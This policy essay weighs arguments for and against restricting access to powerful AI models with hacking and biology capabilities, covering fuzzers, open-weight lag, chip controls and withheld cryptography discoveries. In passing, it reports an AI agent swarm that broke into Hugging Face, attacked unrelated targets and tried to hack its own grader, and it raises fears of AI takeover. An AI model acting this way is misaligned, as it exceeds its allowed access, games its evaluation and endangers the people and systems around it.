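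The argument about skilled attackers doesn't apply to people who couldn't break in before, whom a restriction is most likely to stop. The claim that attackers avoid hosted models also depends on developers continuing to monitor those models. Saxe wants developers to keep monitoring and to respond rapidly to abuse, so the proposal is to relax controls on hosted models rather than remove them. Some attackers evidently do use hosted models, since AI companies learn about misuse partly by catching it on their own services.

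Saxe also points out that AI has so far mostly improved existing tactics, such as reconnaissance and deceptive emails, without causing the crisis that supporters of restriction seem to predict. This is fair evidence about the models that were public at the time but weak evidence about stronger ones, because when Saxe wrote on 1 July, the public had had a model of Mythos Preview's class for only a few days. We would also expect no crisis if the restrictions were working. An autonomous agent did break into Hugging Face later in July, though a single incident isn't a crisis.

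In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, the chief information security officer of the security company Aisle, argues that defenders need the same skill as attackers, because a team can't decide which flaw to fix first without knowing what an attacker could do with it. Restricting AI models with that skill would hurt small companies and public bodies most, because they need AI to do work that large organisations can hire specialists for. Small teams also maintain much of the software that everyone else uses, so the harm would spread to the people who rely on it.

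Baloo's point about skill is convincing, and it means no filter can block everything attackers need without also blocking defenders. It is less clear that small teams lose most, because price may exclude some of them before any filter does. Stamos recalls Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, reporting that it spent about a million dollars on having Mythos search its code. But searches can cost much less. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on the one that found the old OpenBSD bug and several dozen others.

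Wider access to AI that finds security flaws can also burden small software teams. Baloo mentions that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced a month's break from reviewing security reports. AI-generated reports have overwhelmed many open-source projects. AI that repairs flaws would help these teams, but each outsider who gets a better tool for finding flaws may give them more reports to review.

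### The precedent of fuzzers

Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes, which often reveal flaws an attacker could use. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and anyone could download them. Attackers used them, but they became an important part of defence because defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should need extraordinary restrictions if society adapted to these tools without any.

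They admit that the internet's early security problems caused real damage. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Carlini and colleagues also cite fuzzers and expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers eventually, but they warn that attackers could benefit first if developers release the models carelessly. On this reading, the precedent allows for a temporary restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and the Stimson Center concedes that it may have been right for Mythos Preview.

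A fuzzer can find a crash, but a skilled person then has to work out how to turn it into an attack. Mythos Preview can do both. When Anthropic gave its models a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was more concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks than its ability to find flaws. Cloudflare, which protects websites, tested the model on its own code and called it "a different kind of tool" from earlier models, partly because it could combine several small flaws into one attack.

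*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post by someone who reviewed Mythos Preview with the research group Epoch AI, considers finding flaws and exploiting them separately. Finding flaws should favour defenders in the long run. Software has so many flaws that attackers and defenders have each found only a small share, and mostly different ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and attackers find 10 at random. If defenders independently find and fix 10, attackers can still use about nine of theirs, but if defenders fix 80, attackers can use only about two.

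Fuzzers never got defenders that far, because they take a lot of work to set up and leave much important software largely untested. AI is easier to apply widely. The post's guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code Mythos Preview reviewed. AI may therefore help defenders more than fuzzers did. The benefit will take time because many devices rarely or never receive updates, so 2026 and 2027 are likely to be rough, according to the post.

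Writing attacks mostly helps attackers. In 2025, researchers and companies published about 4,000 flaws with the most serious rating, but the US cybersecurity agency added only about 240 flaws to its list of those that attackers were known to use. The post suggests that attackers mainly lacked the time to exploit the rest. AI could remove that limit, and it could also make small organisations worth the effort of breaking into. Writing attacks does have one important defensive use, because a working attack proves that a reported flaw is real and shows how urgent it is.

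The fuzzer precedent is therefore a good argument for sharing tools that find flaws, but a weaker one for sharing tools that also write complete attacks. It is hard to share a model that does only the former, because explaining a flaw well is part of the work of exploiting it. Anthropic tried a compromise with Fable 5, which would look for individual flaws but was not supposed to build complete attacks.

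### Can a control be both leaky and costly?

The objection is that controls don't stop attackers, who can get the same help elsewhere, and that they harm defenders, who lose something they need. These two claims seem to conflict, because a defender can often switch to the same substitute as an attacker. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports the claim, made in the letter that Stamos organised, that models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi had similar capabilities to those the jailbreak unlocked. If so, the ban on Fable 5 protected very little, but defenders could also get those capabilities from the other models.

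The two claims can both be true if the control is costly to enforce. Suppose that, without any substitutes, a control would prevent harm worth 100, block benefits worth 60, and cost 10 to enforce. The net gain is 30. If substitutes give both harmful and legitimate users four-fifths of what they would otherwise lose, the control prevents harm worth 20 and blocks benefits worth 12, but enforcement still costs 10. There is now a net loss of 2, even though the control burdens users less. If the government also responds to the use of substitutes by tightening enforcement, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, the loss grows.

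A control also does worse if attackers find substitutes more easily than defenders do, as the earlier filter example showed. Baloo and Saxe both give reasons to expect this. Defenders have to work within budgets and purchasing rules, while attackers can modify an open-weight model however they like.

Changing models also takes work, even if the new one is equally good. Stamos considered it lucky that Fable 5 had been public only briefly before the ban, since hardly anyone had built it into important systems. A sudden ban on the widely used Claude Opus 4.8 would have caused failures around the world, because most companies had no tested backup. It would not have hindered attackers who already ran their own models.

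Some evidence points the other way. Hugging Face's staff switched to an open-weight model during an emergency and still finished their analysis in hours. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests can hinder casual attackers, who are least able to find or modify a substitute. A control that others can evade could therefore still be worthwhile if casual attackers do much of the damage. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* suggests they might, since it warns that AI could multiply the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people by ten or more. Much of the disagreement over controls on hacking is therefore about which attackers to worry about. Saxe is concerned with skilled teams, whom the restrictions hinder least.

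### If AI is not a normal technology

Some critics reject the assumption that AI will resemble earlier technologies. An article in War on the Rocks compared Mythos to the atomic bomb, arguing that Mythos promises almost anyone a power to coerce that only the strongest governments used to have. This seems exaggerated for Mythos itself. Stamos thinks it is probably the best model for finding flaws, but that people still need a little security knowledge to use such models. Anthropic's engineers succeeded without formal security training, but they had technical skills that most people lack.

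The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* bases a broader reply on where AI is going. In 2025 its authors, who forecast AI development, expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and then to become far more capable than people. They doubt that email filters and better software security would work against such a system. A good password protects someone from an ordinary criminal, but not from a national intelligence service determined to get in. They agree that ordinary safeguards are useful early on, when they can give people time to develop better ones.

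This reply is mainly about AI systems that act against people, whereas most of Kapoor and Narayanan's case is about people who misuse AI. But the speed of progress matters for misuse too. Upgrading a hospital's computers or passing a law takes years, however fast AI improves. If dangerous abilities arrive every few months, resilience may never catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between fast access and slow adoption then weakens their case, because hospitals and agencies are among the slow adopters.

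The AI Futures Project also objects to how Kapoor and Narayanan treat uncertain risks. The 2025 essay calls catastrophe from AI systems that defy their developers "speculative", because the true risk might be zero, and contrasts it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project adds that some people dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because nobody had yet proved that it would spread worldwide. It would have been a mistake then to wait for demonstrated harm, as policymakers are encouraged to do under the first mark of an extraordinary intervention. Kapoor and Narayanan do allow for precaution if the justification is strong enough, so the disagreement is about how strong it must be.

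They also concede that their advice depends on what AI becomes. The 2025 essay says that if AI became superintelligent, limiting it to a few developers whom governments could monitor would be appealing and possibly necessary. They add that the open models they favour might make such a system harder to control. Even so, they suspect that restrictive policies would increase the danger by encouraging developers to give AI systems more autonomy and more access to sensitive data. For now they recommend promoting open models cautiously, while governments prepare to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

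## The case for restricting the most dangerous capabilities

Restrictions on AI can be worthwhile even if it isn't superintelligent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss superintelligence at length in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but their argument for limiting access starts from a nearer danger, that AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon or disable a power grid. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think AI has more in common with nuclear, chemical and biological technology than with electricity or the printing press.

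### Why threats may not be enough

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, much as a state that launches nuclear weapons can expect retaliation. The researchers think terrorist groups and small pariah states are too unpredictable for such threats to deter them reliably, and therefore want to limit what these groups can do. AI may also make cyberattacks harder to trace, and nobody can retaliate against an attacker they can't identify.

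The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise, but it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If AI guided a similar group through designing a pathogen, finding materials and spreading it, the group might do far more damage, because a virus, unlike sarin, copies itself.

The argument is strongest for groups like this, which want mass death and seem to care little about what happens to them. Most criminals who hack for money have reason to fear prison, and even a pariah state has leaders and territory that others can threaten. The argument is therefore stronger for restricting help with biological weapons than for restricting help with hacking.

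Hendrycks and colleagues would let a dual-use technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They think biology fails this test because developing a vaccine or cure takes much longer than releasing a virus. Critical infrastructure fails it too, because power grids and water systems often run old software that can't be updated, either because an update would interrupt service or because the developer has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient, which is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about fuzzers. The rule is hard to apply to AI, though, since a model that finds flaws in browsers can probably find them in a water plant's software too.

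### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several layers of control because they assume each will sometimes fail. One is compute security, which means knowing where high-end AI chips are and preventing smuggling. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would confirm that old chips had been disposed of, not resold. A chip can estimate its own position by timing signals from known landmarks. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in. The chip could then switch itself off if someone moved it without permission.

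This is their answer to the claim that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power behind a model and its benchmark scores. That is good evidence that the strongest models need many chips, but a dangerous model may not be among the strongest. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time, and a group that downloads a finished model needs far fewer chips than its developer did. Chip controls would therefore do little to stop terrorists if someone published a dangerous model's weights.

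Information security is meant to prevent that. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle, but they don't think companies can realistically keep out a superpower's spies. Attempting it could take years and drive away talent, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They think publishing weights could be far more dangerous than letting a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. They suggest an international agreement not to publish the weights of models that match expert virologists.

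AI security covers the models that companies offer to the public. Developers would train these models to refuse help with weapons. They would also filter requests and answers, and interrupt a model when its internal activity relates to weapons. Some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past these safeguards. Governments would have to test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. However, Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing would work, because best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest a law that presumes developers partly responsible when someone uses their model to cause serious harm.

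### Whether the plan keeps the benefits

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that safeguards could obstruct science, and their main remedy is to check who the user is. A virologist who showed a legitimate need would get access to capabilities withheld from the public. New anonymous accounts would face safeguards that business customers would not, and a company could cut off anyone who abused their access. Chip sellers with a good record might earn exemptions from licensing if they reported every resale. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the controls as a way to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

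This answers much of the objection for a virologist at a university, who might lose only the time it takes to apply. It does less for a student or an independent researcher, who may have no institution to vouch for them. The exemption for businesses also looks risky, since Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals through front companies.

The ban on publishing weights would probably sacrifice the most benefits, because it would apply to the whole model. A general model with expert knowledge of virology can also write software and translate documents, and people who need to run it on their own machines would lose those uses too. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some advanced systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Open-weight models are at most about a year behind the most advanced systems, so a ban based on such tests might already cover the best of them.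 A threshold based on how much a model helps beginners in a real laboratory would probably allow more models to be published. Developers could also try to remove a model's knowledge of virology before publishing it, which would preserve most other uses.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet Kapoor and Narayanan's demand for a stopping point by naming a threshold for publishing model weights and preferring liability to licensing, but they don't estimate how much legitimate users would lose.

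### The argument from unequal stakes

Many people who favour restrictions would accept a large loss of benefits because they think that loss is limited and mostly a delay, whereas some catastrophes would be far larger and impossible to undo. A company that withholds a model today can still decide to publish it next year, after people have learned more about the danger, but it can't recall a model that it has already published.

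A simple formula shows how strong this argument can be:

> Required cut in risk = (share of benefits delayed × years of delay) ÷ years of benefits a catastrophe would destroy

Suppose a restriction delays a tenth of AI's benefits by one year, and a catastrophe would destroy all of its benefits for a century. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If we also count the people a catastrophe would kill, an even smaller reduction would justify the restriction.

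But even if society eventually gets a delayed benefit, it may come too late for the people who needed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually produce treatments that prevent 1 percent of those deaths, delaying the treatments by a year would result in about 600,000 more deaths. On Righetti's central estimate, eliminating the AI-related increase in epidemics started by lone attackers would save 12,000 lives a year on average. A control that achieved this for one year would cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the treatments by more than about a week.

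This comparison omits attacks by groups and states. Most controls also wouldn't delay medicine in general. A filter on dangerous virology, for example, has little effect on heart disease research. Still, a count of expected deaths doesn't clearly favour restriction. The argument from unequal stakes is much stronger if society might never recover from the catastrophe, but there is little agreement on how likely that is, as Clancy's 140-fold gap between estimates of extinction risk shows.

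Restrictions can also do permanent harm. Withholding a model that would have helped scientists stop a pandemic in time could cause the kind of disaster the restriction was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI surveillance could keep a totalitarian regime in power indefinitely. Anyone who counts a small chance of irreversible harm from releasing a model should also count these risks, even if they are small.

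The size of a catastrophe doesn't justify a control that fails to prevent it, either. Suppose the restriction in the earlier example would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but substitutes remove four-fifths of that effect, so it just breaks even. It would do better if governments used the time before attackers caught up to make an attack harder, for example by screening DNA orders, because some of the protection would then last.

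### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in a general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck. Nuclear weapons, for example, turned out to need rare materials and large facilities. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and an electric current, a few people who wanted to could have destroyed civilisation. Even if only one person in a million wanted to, that would be about 8,000 people today.

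According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes in important ways. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably solve problems that require all countries to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them.

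Bostrom considers holding back particular technologies and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough. The remaining options are much stronger policing and global governance. In an extreme case, everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, while software alerted officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and warns that a despot could abuse such a system.

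This surveillance can be a reason to restrict early, although it also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about where enforcement leads. As long as a dangerous capability requires a large data centre, a government can control it by monitoring a few companies. If anyone can run it on a laptop, preventing misuse might require monitoring everyone. Early restrictions could give society time to find a defence that makes such monitoring unnecessary, such as faster vaccine development. If no defence arrives, the restrictions may only postpone the surveillance.

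Current AI is some way from Bostrom's extreme case, because governments can still control some of the materials for a biological weapon without monitoring everyone's computer use.

### Slowing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei proposes slowing the rate at which AI becomes more capable, which differs from limiting who can use it. His first reason is that AI now does much of the work of building its successors, and progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His second is the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

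Vetting customers wouldn't solve either problem, because the danger comes from the AI system itself and can arise before any customer has access. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI systems more reliable. He saw little point in a pause when an open letter called for one in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

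*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. When a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable ones. Unlike these steps, Anthropic's separate pause on general releases limits who gets a model that already exists.

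Slowing the frontier makes everyone wait longer for the next model, whereas an access limit denies a virologist or a penetration tester something that others already have. A slowdown takes nothing away from current users, requires no identity checks and blocks no honest requests. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that organisations need decades to adopt new technology, most of them would hardly notice a delay of a few weeks, because they haven't made full use of the models they have. Researchers who rely on the strongest models would notice more. If the whole field slowed by six weeks and the treatments in the earlier example arrived six weeks later, about 70,000 people would die waiting. A delay at one company does far less harm because its competitors carry on, but for the same reason it gives society less time.

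A slowdown also does nothing about misuse of existing models. It delays new dangerous capabilities, but once a capability exists, only limits on access can slow its spread. If the leading companies slow down and open-weight developers don't, those developers will catch up sooner.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation for the belief that Anthropic can build it safely, or that the company would notice in time if it couldn't. He also thinks America's lead over China is large enough that the threat of authoritarian states getting there first is a weaker reason than Amodei suggests. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every country joined it.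 Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports, but expects that a determined company could game them.

Coordination between leading companies could also protect them from competition. Amodei sees an advantage in developers being able to slow down together without giving up their commercial lead, and acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Customers and smaller rivals might reasonably worry about an agreement that keeps the same companies ahead. Outside evaluators could check whether the companies had slowed down, but they couldn't ensure that the benefits of the slowdown were shared fairly.

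### The withheld discoveries in cryptography

The main evidence about withholding a dangerous discovery, as opposed to a model, comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online information private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both.

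Anthropic was more careful with its next results, on the lattice methods behind new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic shared them privately with several cryptographers in November while rumours of a disaster spread. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, and outside cryptographers concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes Elliot Glazer, who called the weeks of secrecy shameful and blamed them for unnecessary panic. Knodel instead blames the breathless commentary and wishes people had waited.

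Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) revealed that AI companies had made other discoveries, which did affect encryption in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

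The US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research and to continue it only through small teams that coordinate with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Axios reported that Google received a request too and that it was unclear which companies had complied, according to the Turkish article *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*. The joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause.

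The case for withholding the attacks is strong. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and nobody can take back a published method. Better encryption also won't protect messages that someone has already copied, and WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to read later.

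Secrecy seems to have harmed ordinary users little, because they can protect themselves without knowing how the attacks work. The newer standards don't share the weaknesses, so the government could urge everyone to switch sooner. Cloudflare brought its own deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. Withholding the findings would have been much harder to defend if no replacement had existed and outside experts had been needed to invent one. Even so, organisations have to decide how urgently to act without seeing the evidence. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) reports that the technology companies briefed on the discoveries asked the government for more detail.

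*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but argues against slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She welcomes cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, especially when people need time to fix systems in use. But cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and she thinks it is unrealistic to expect mathematical discoveries to stay within one country or a few companies.

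OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, which supports her last point. If two companies could do it within months, others may soon follow, and a pause would leave defenders less prepared. A pause might still delay a discovery that only the strongest unreleased models could make, or prevent a thief from stealing the result. But it would also delay reassuring results. Three of Anthropic's four lattice papers increased the company's confidence in a related family of encryption methods, which helps people choose what to switch to.

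The new safeguards on commercial models may do more harm than the secrecy about these findings. To test whether an encryption method is safe, an academic has to try to break it, and a model that won't help attackers may refuse to help with that too. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep testing cryptography with their unreleased models, so more of the work may move inside the companies, where other cryptographers can't check it.

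## Delaying the spread while society prepares, and what the delay costs

A control that will eventually fail can still be worthwhile if society becomes harder to harm in the meantime. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued for this position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. She shares their view of the danger from terrorists but disagrees that the main response should be to stop powerful AI from spreading.

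### Why a fixed capability gets harder to contain

Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but once a developer has reached some level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner, whose argument depends on both trends, says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

She therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the strongest systems can do at the time, so a government only has to watch the few developers who can afford the largest clusters. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a beginner make smallpox at home. More people can reach that level each year, so the government has to watch more of them. Preventing terrorism requires a fixed-capability target, because a terrorist needs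 only enough help to succeed, however much better the newest models are.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

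Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the falling costs with a simple model:

> Performance = f(money spent on computing for training)

Better chips and better algorithms have two effects over time. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can train a model that good. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the richest developers move ahead too. Pilz and colleagues adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

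The older figures in their paper show how fast the access effect can be. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, while the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Together, those rates halve the cost about every six and a half months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.2 million to match three years later. Language models seem to have followed a similar path. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

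The performance effect may help defenders, because the largest developers usually discover a dangerous capability first and can use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage even over people with better models. A better model also helps less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so a better one is hardly more useful. Similarly, if a model already gives an attacker everything needed to make a pathogen, its successors add little to the threat, but they may not speed up vaccine manufacture much either.

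Falling training costs limit how long a delay can last. The delay can end much sooner if a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, because other people can then use the model without training their own.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly forecast that the capability is coming, which may be before any model has it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example through trials of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Toner supports some restrictions for this purpose, including keeping the strongest new models private until open equivalents appear months or years later.

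Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, which seems slightly unfair, since they also present their controls as a way to give governments time. When she presses other supporters of non-proliferation, she finds that many only want to delay open releases by a year or two, and worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control. She thinks they would be more convincing if they said so, because onlookers otherwise assume that they want permanent surveillance.

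Toner makes two explicit exceptions to her argument. The first is for any policy aimed at the frontier. Chip export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. The second is for the danger that AI systems themselves take control. Toner is much less confident that societies could adapt to this, because they have often adapted to criminals using new tools but have no experience with machines more capable than people.

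She also admits that the buffer may be too short. If several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and international conflict, she doesn't like humanity's chances. This is a serious concession, because fast progress is why many people want controls. But it doesn't clearly favour permanent controls, since they would face the same falling costs.

### What society can do with the time

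Bernardi and colleagues call the work that a buffer allows "adaptation", which means reducing the harm from a capability without changing what exists or who has it. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, depending on where it acts in the chain of events described earlier, from development to wider damage. Their example for all three is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

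Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could hide its employees' names and contact details, and the police could make punishment more likely. Defence is meant to make the emails fail if the criminal sends them anyway. The company could train its staff, install software that warns them about suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy is meant to reduce the harm if the criminal gets the files and sells them to a foreign state. If the company has also stored false documents on its servers, the buyer may not know which designs to trust. The government could also give experienced engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, because documents are often of little use without practical knowledge.

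These measures take very different amounts of time. A company can remove its staff list from its website in an afternoon, but changing who may open which files could take months.

Delay alone doesn't produce any of this. Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian deaths on British roads have fallen partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people became more careful. Toner suggests comparable projects to prepare for AI in cybersecurity and biology, though only as sketches because she isn't an expert in either field. The cybersecurity projects include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. The biology projects include stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

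### How long the delay lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures how much time society has to prepare. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this lag a "preparation time" for defenders in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

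Other researchers have measured the lag differently. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar Epoch index for hacking alone. The safety research firm Lyptus Research based its estimate on how long human experts take to complete the tasks that models can do, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its earlier estimates.

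| Source and date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| The Decoder, April 2026 | Hacking | about 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well given how different their methods are, and about half a year seems a reasonable working figure for the lag in hacking. It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI's own measurements of it fell, but the latest estimate is back at the upper end of its range.

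For particular abilities, society can also have longer to prepare than the average lag suggests. *How far behind are open models* records how long each threshold stayed out of open models' reach. The open model Kimi K2.5 closed one gap that had lasted about 10 months, although its overall lag behind the frontier was shorter.

Six months is a large gap when AI is improving this quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model six months behind can complete tasks only about 40 percent as long, so defenders with the best models would keep a substantial advantage if they could use those models in time.

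There seems to be no comparable estimate for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. The virology test scores that Hendrycks and colleagues cited can't substitute for one, because they don't measure how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

Running a downloaded model has become cheap. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $15.17 per task with the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The gap was wider in another comparison, where Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models. That lag is shorter than Toner's "couple of years".

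### What happened after Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had already beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks. OpenAI limited the model's strongest cybersecurity functions to users it had vetted.

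Open-weight models seemed further behind at that point. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding flaws with extra prompting. But Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working attack. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

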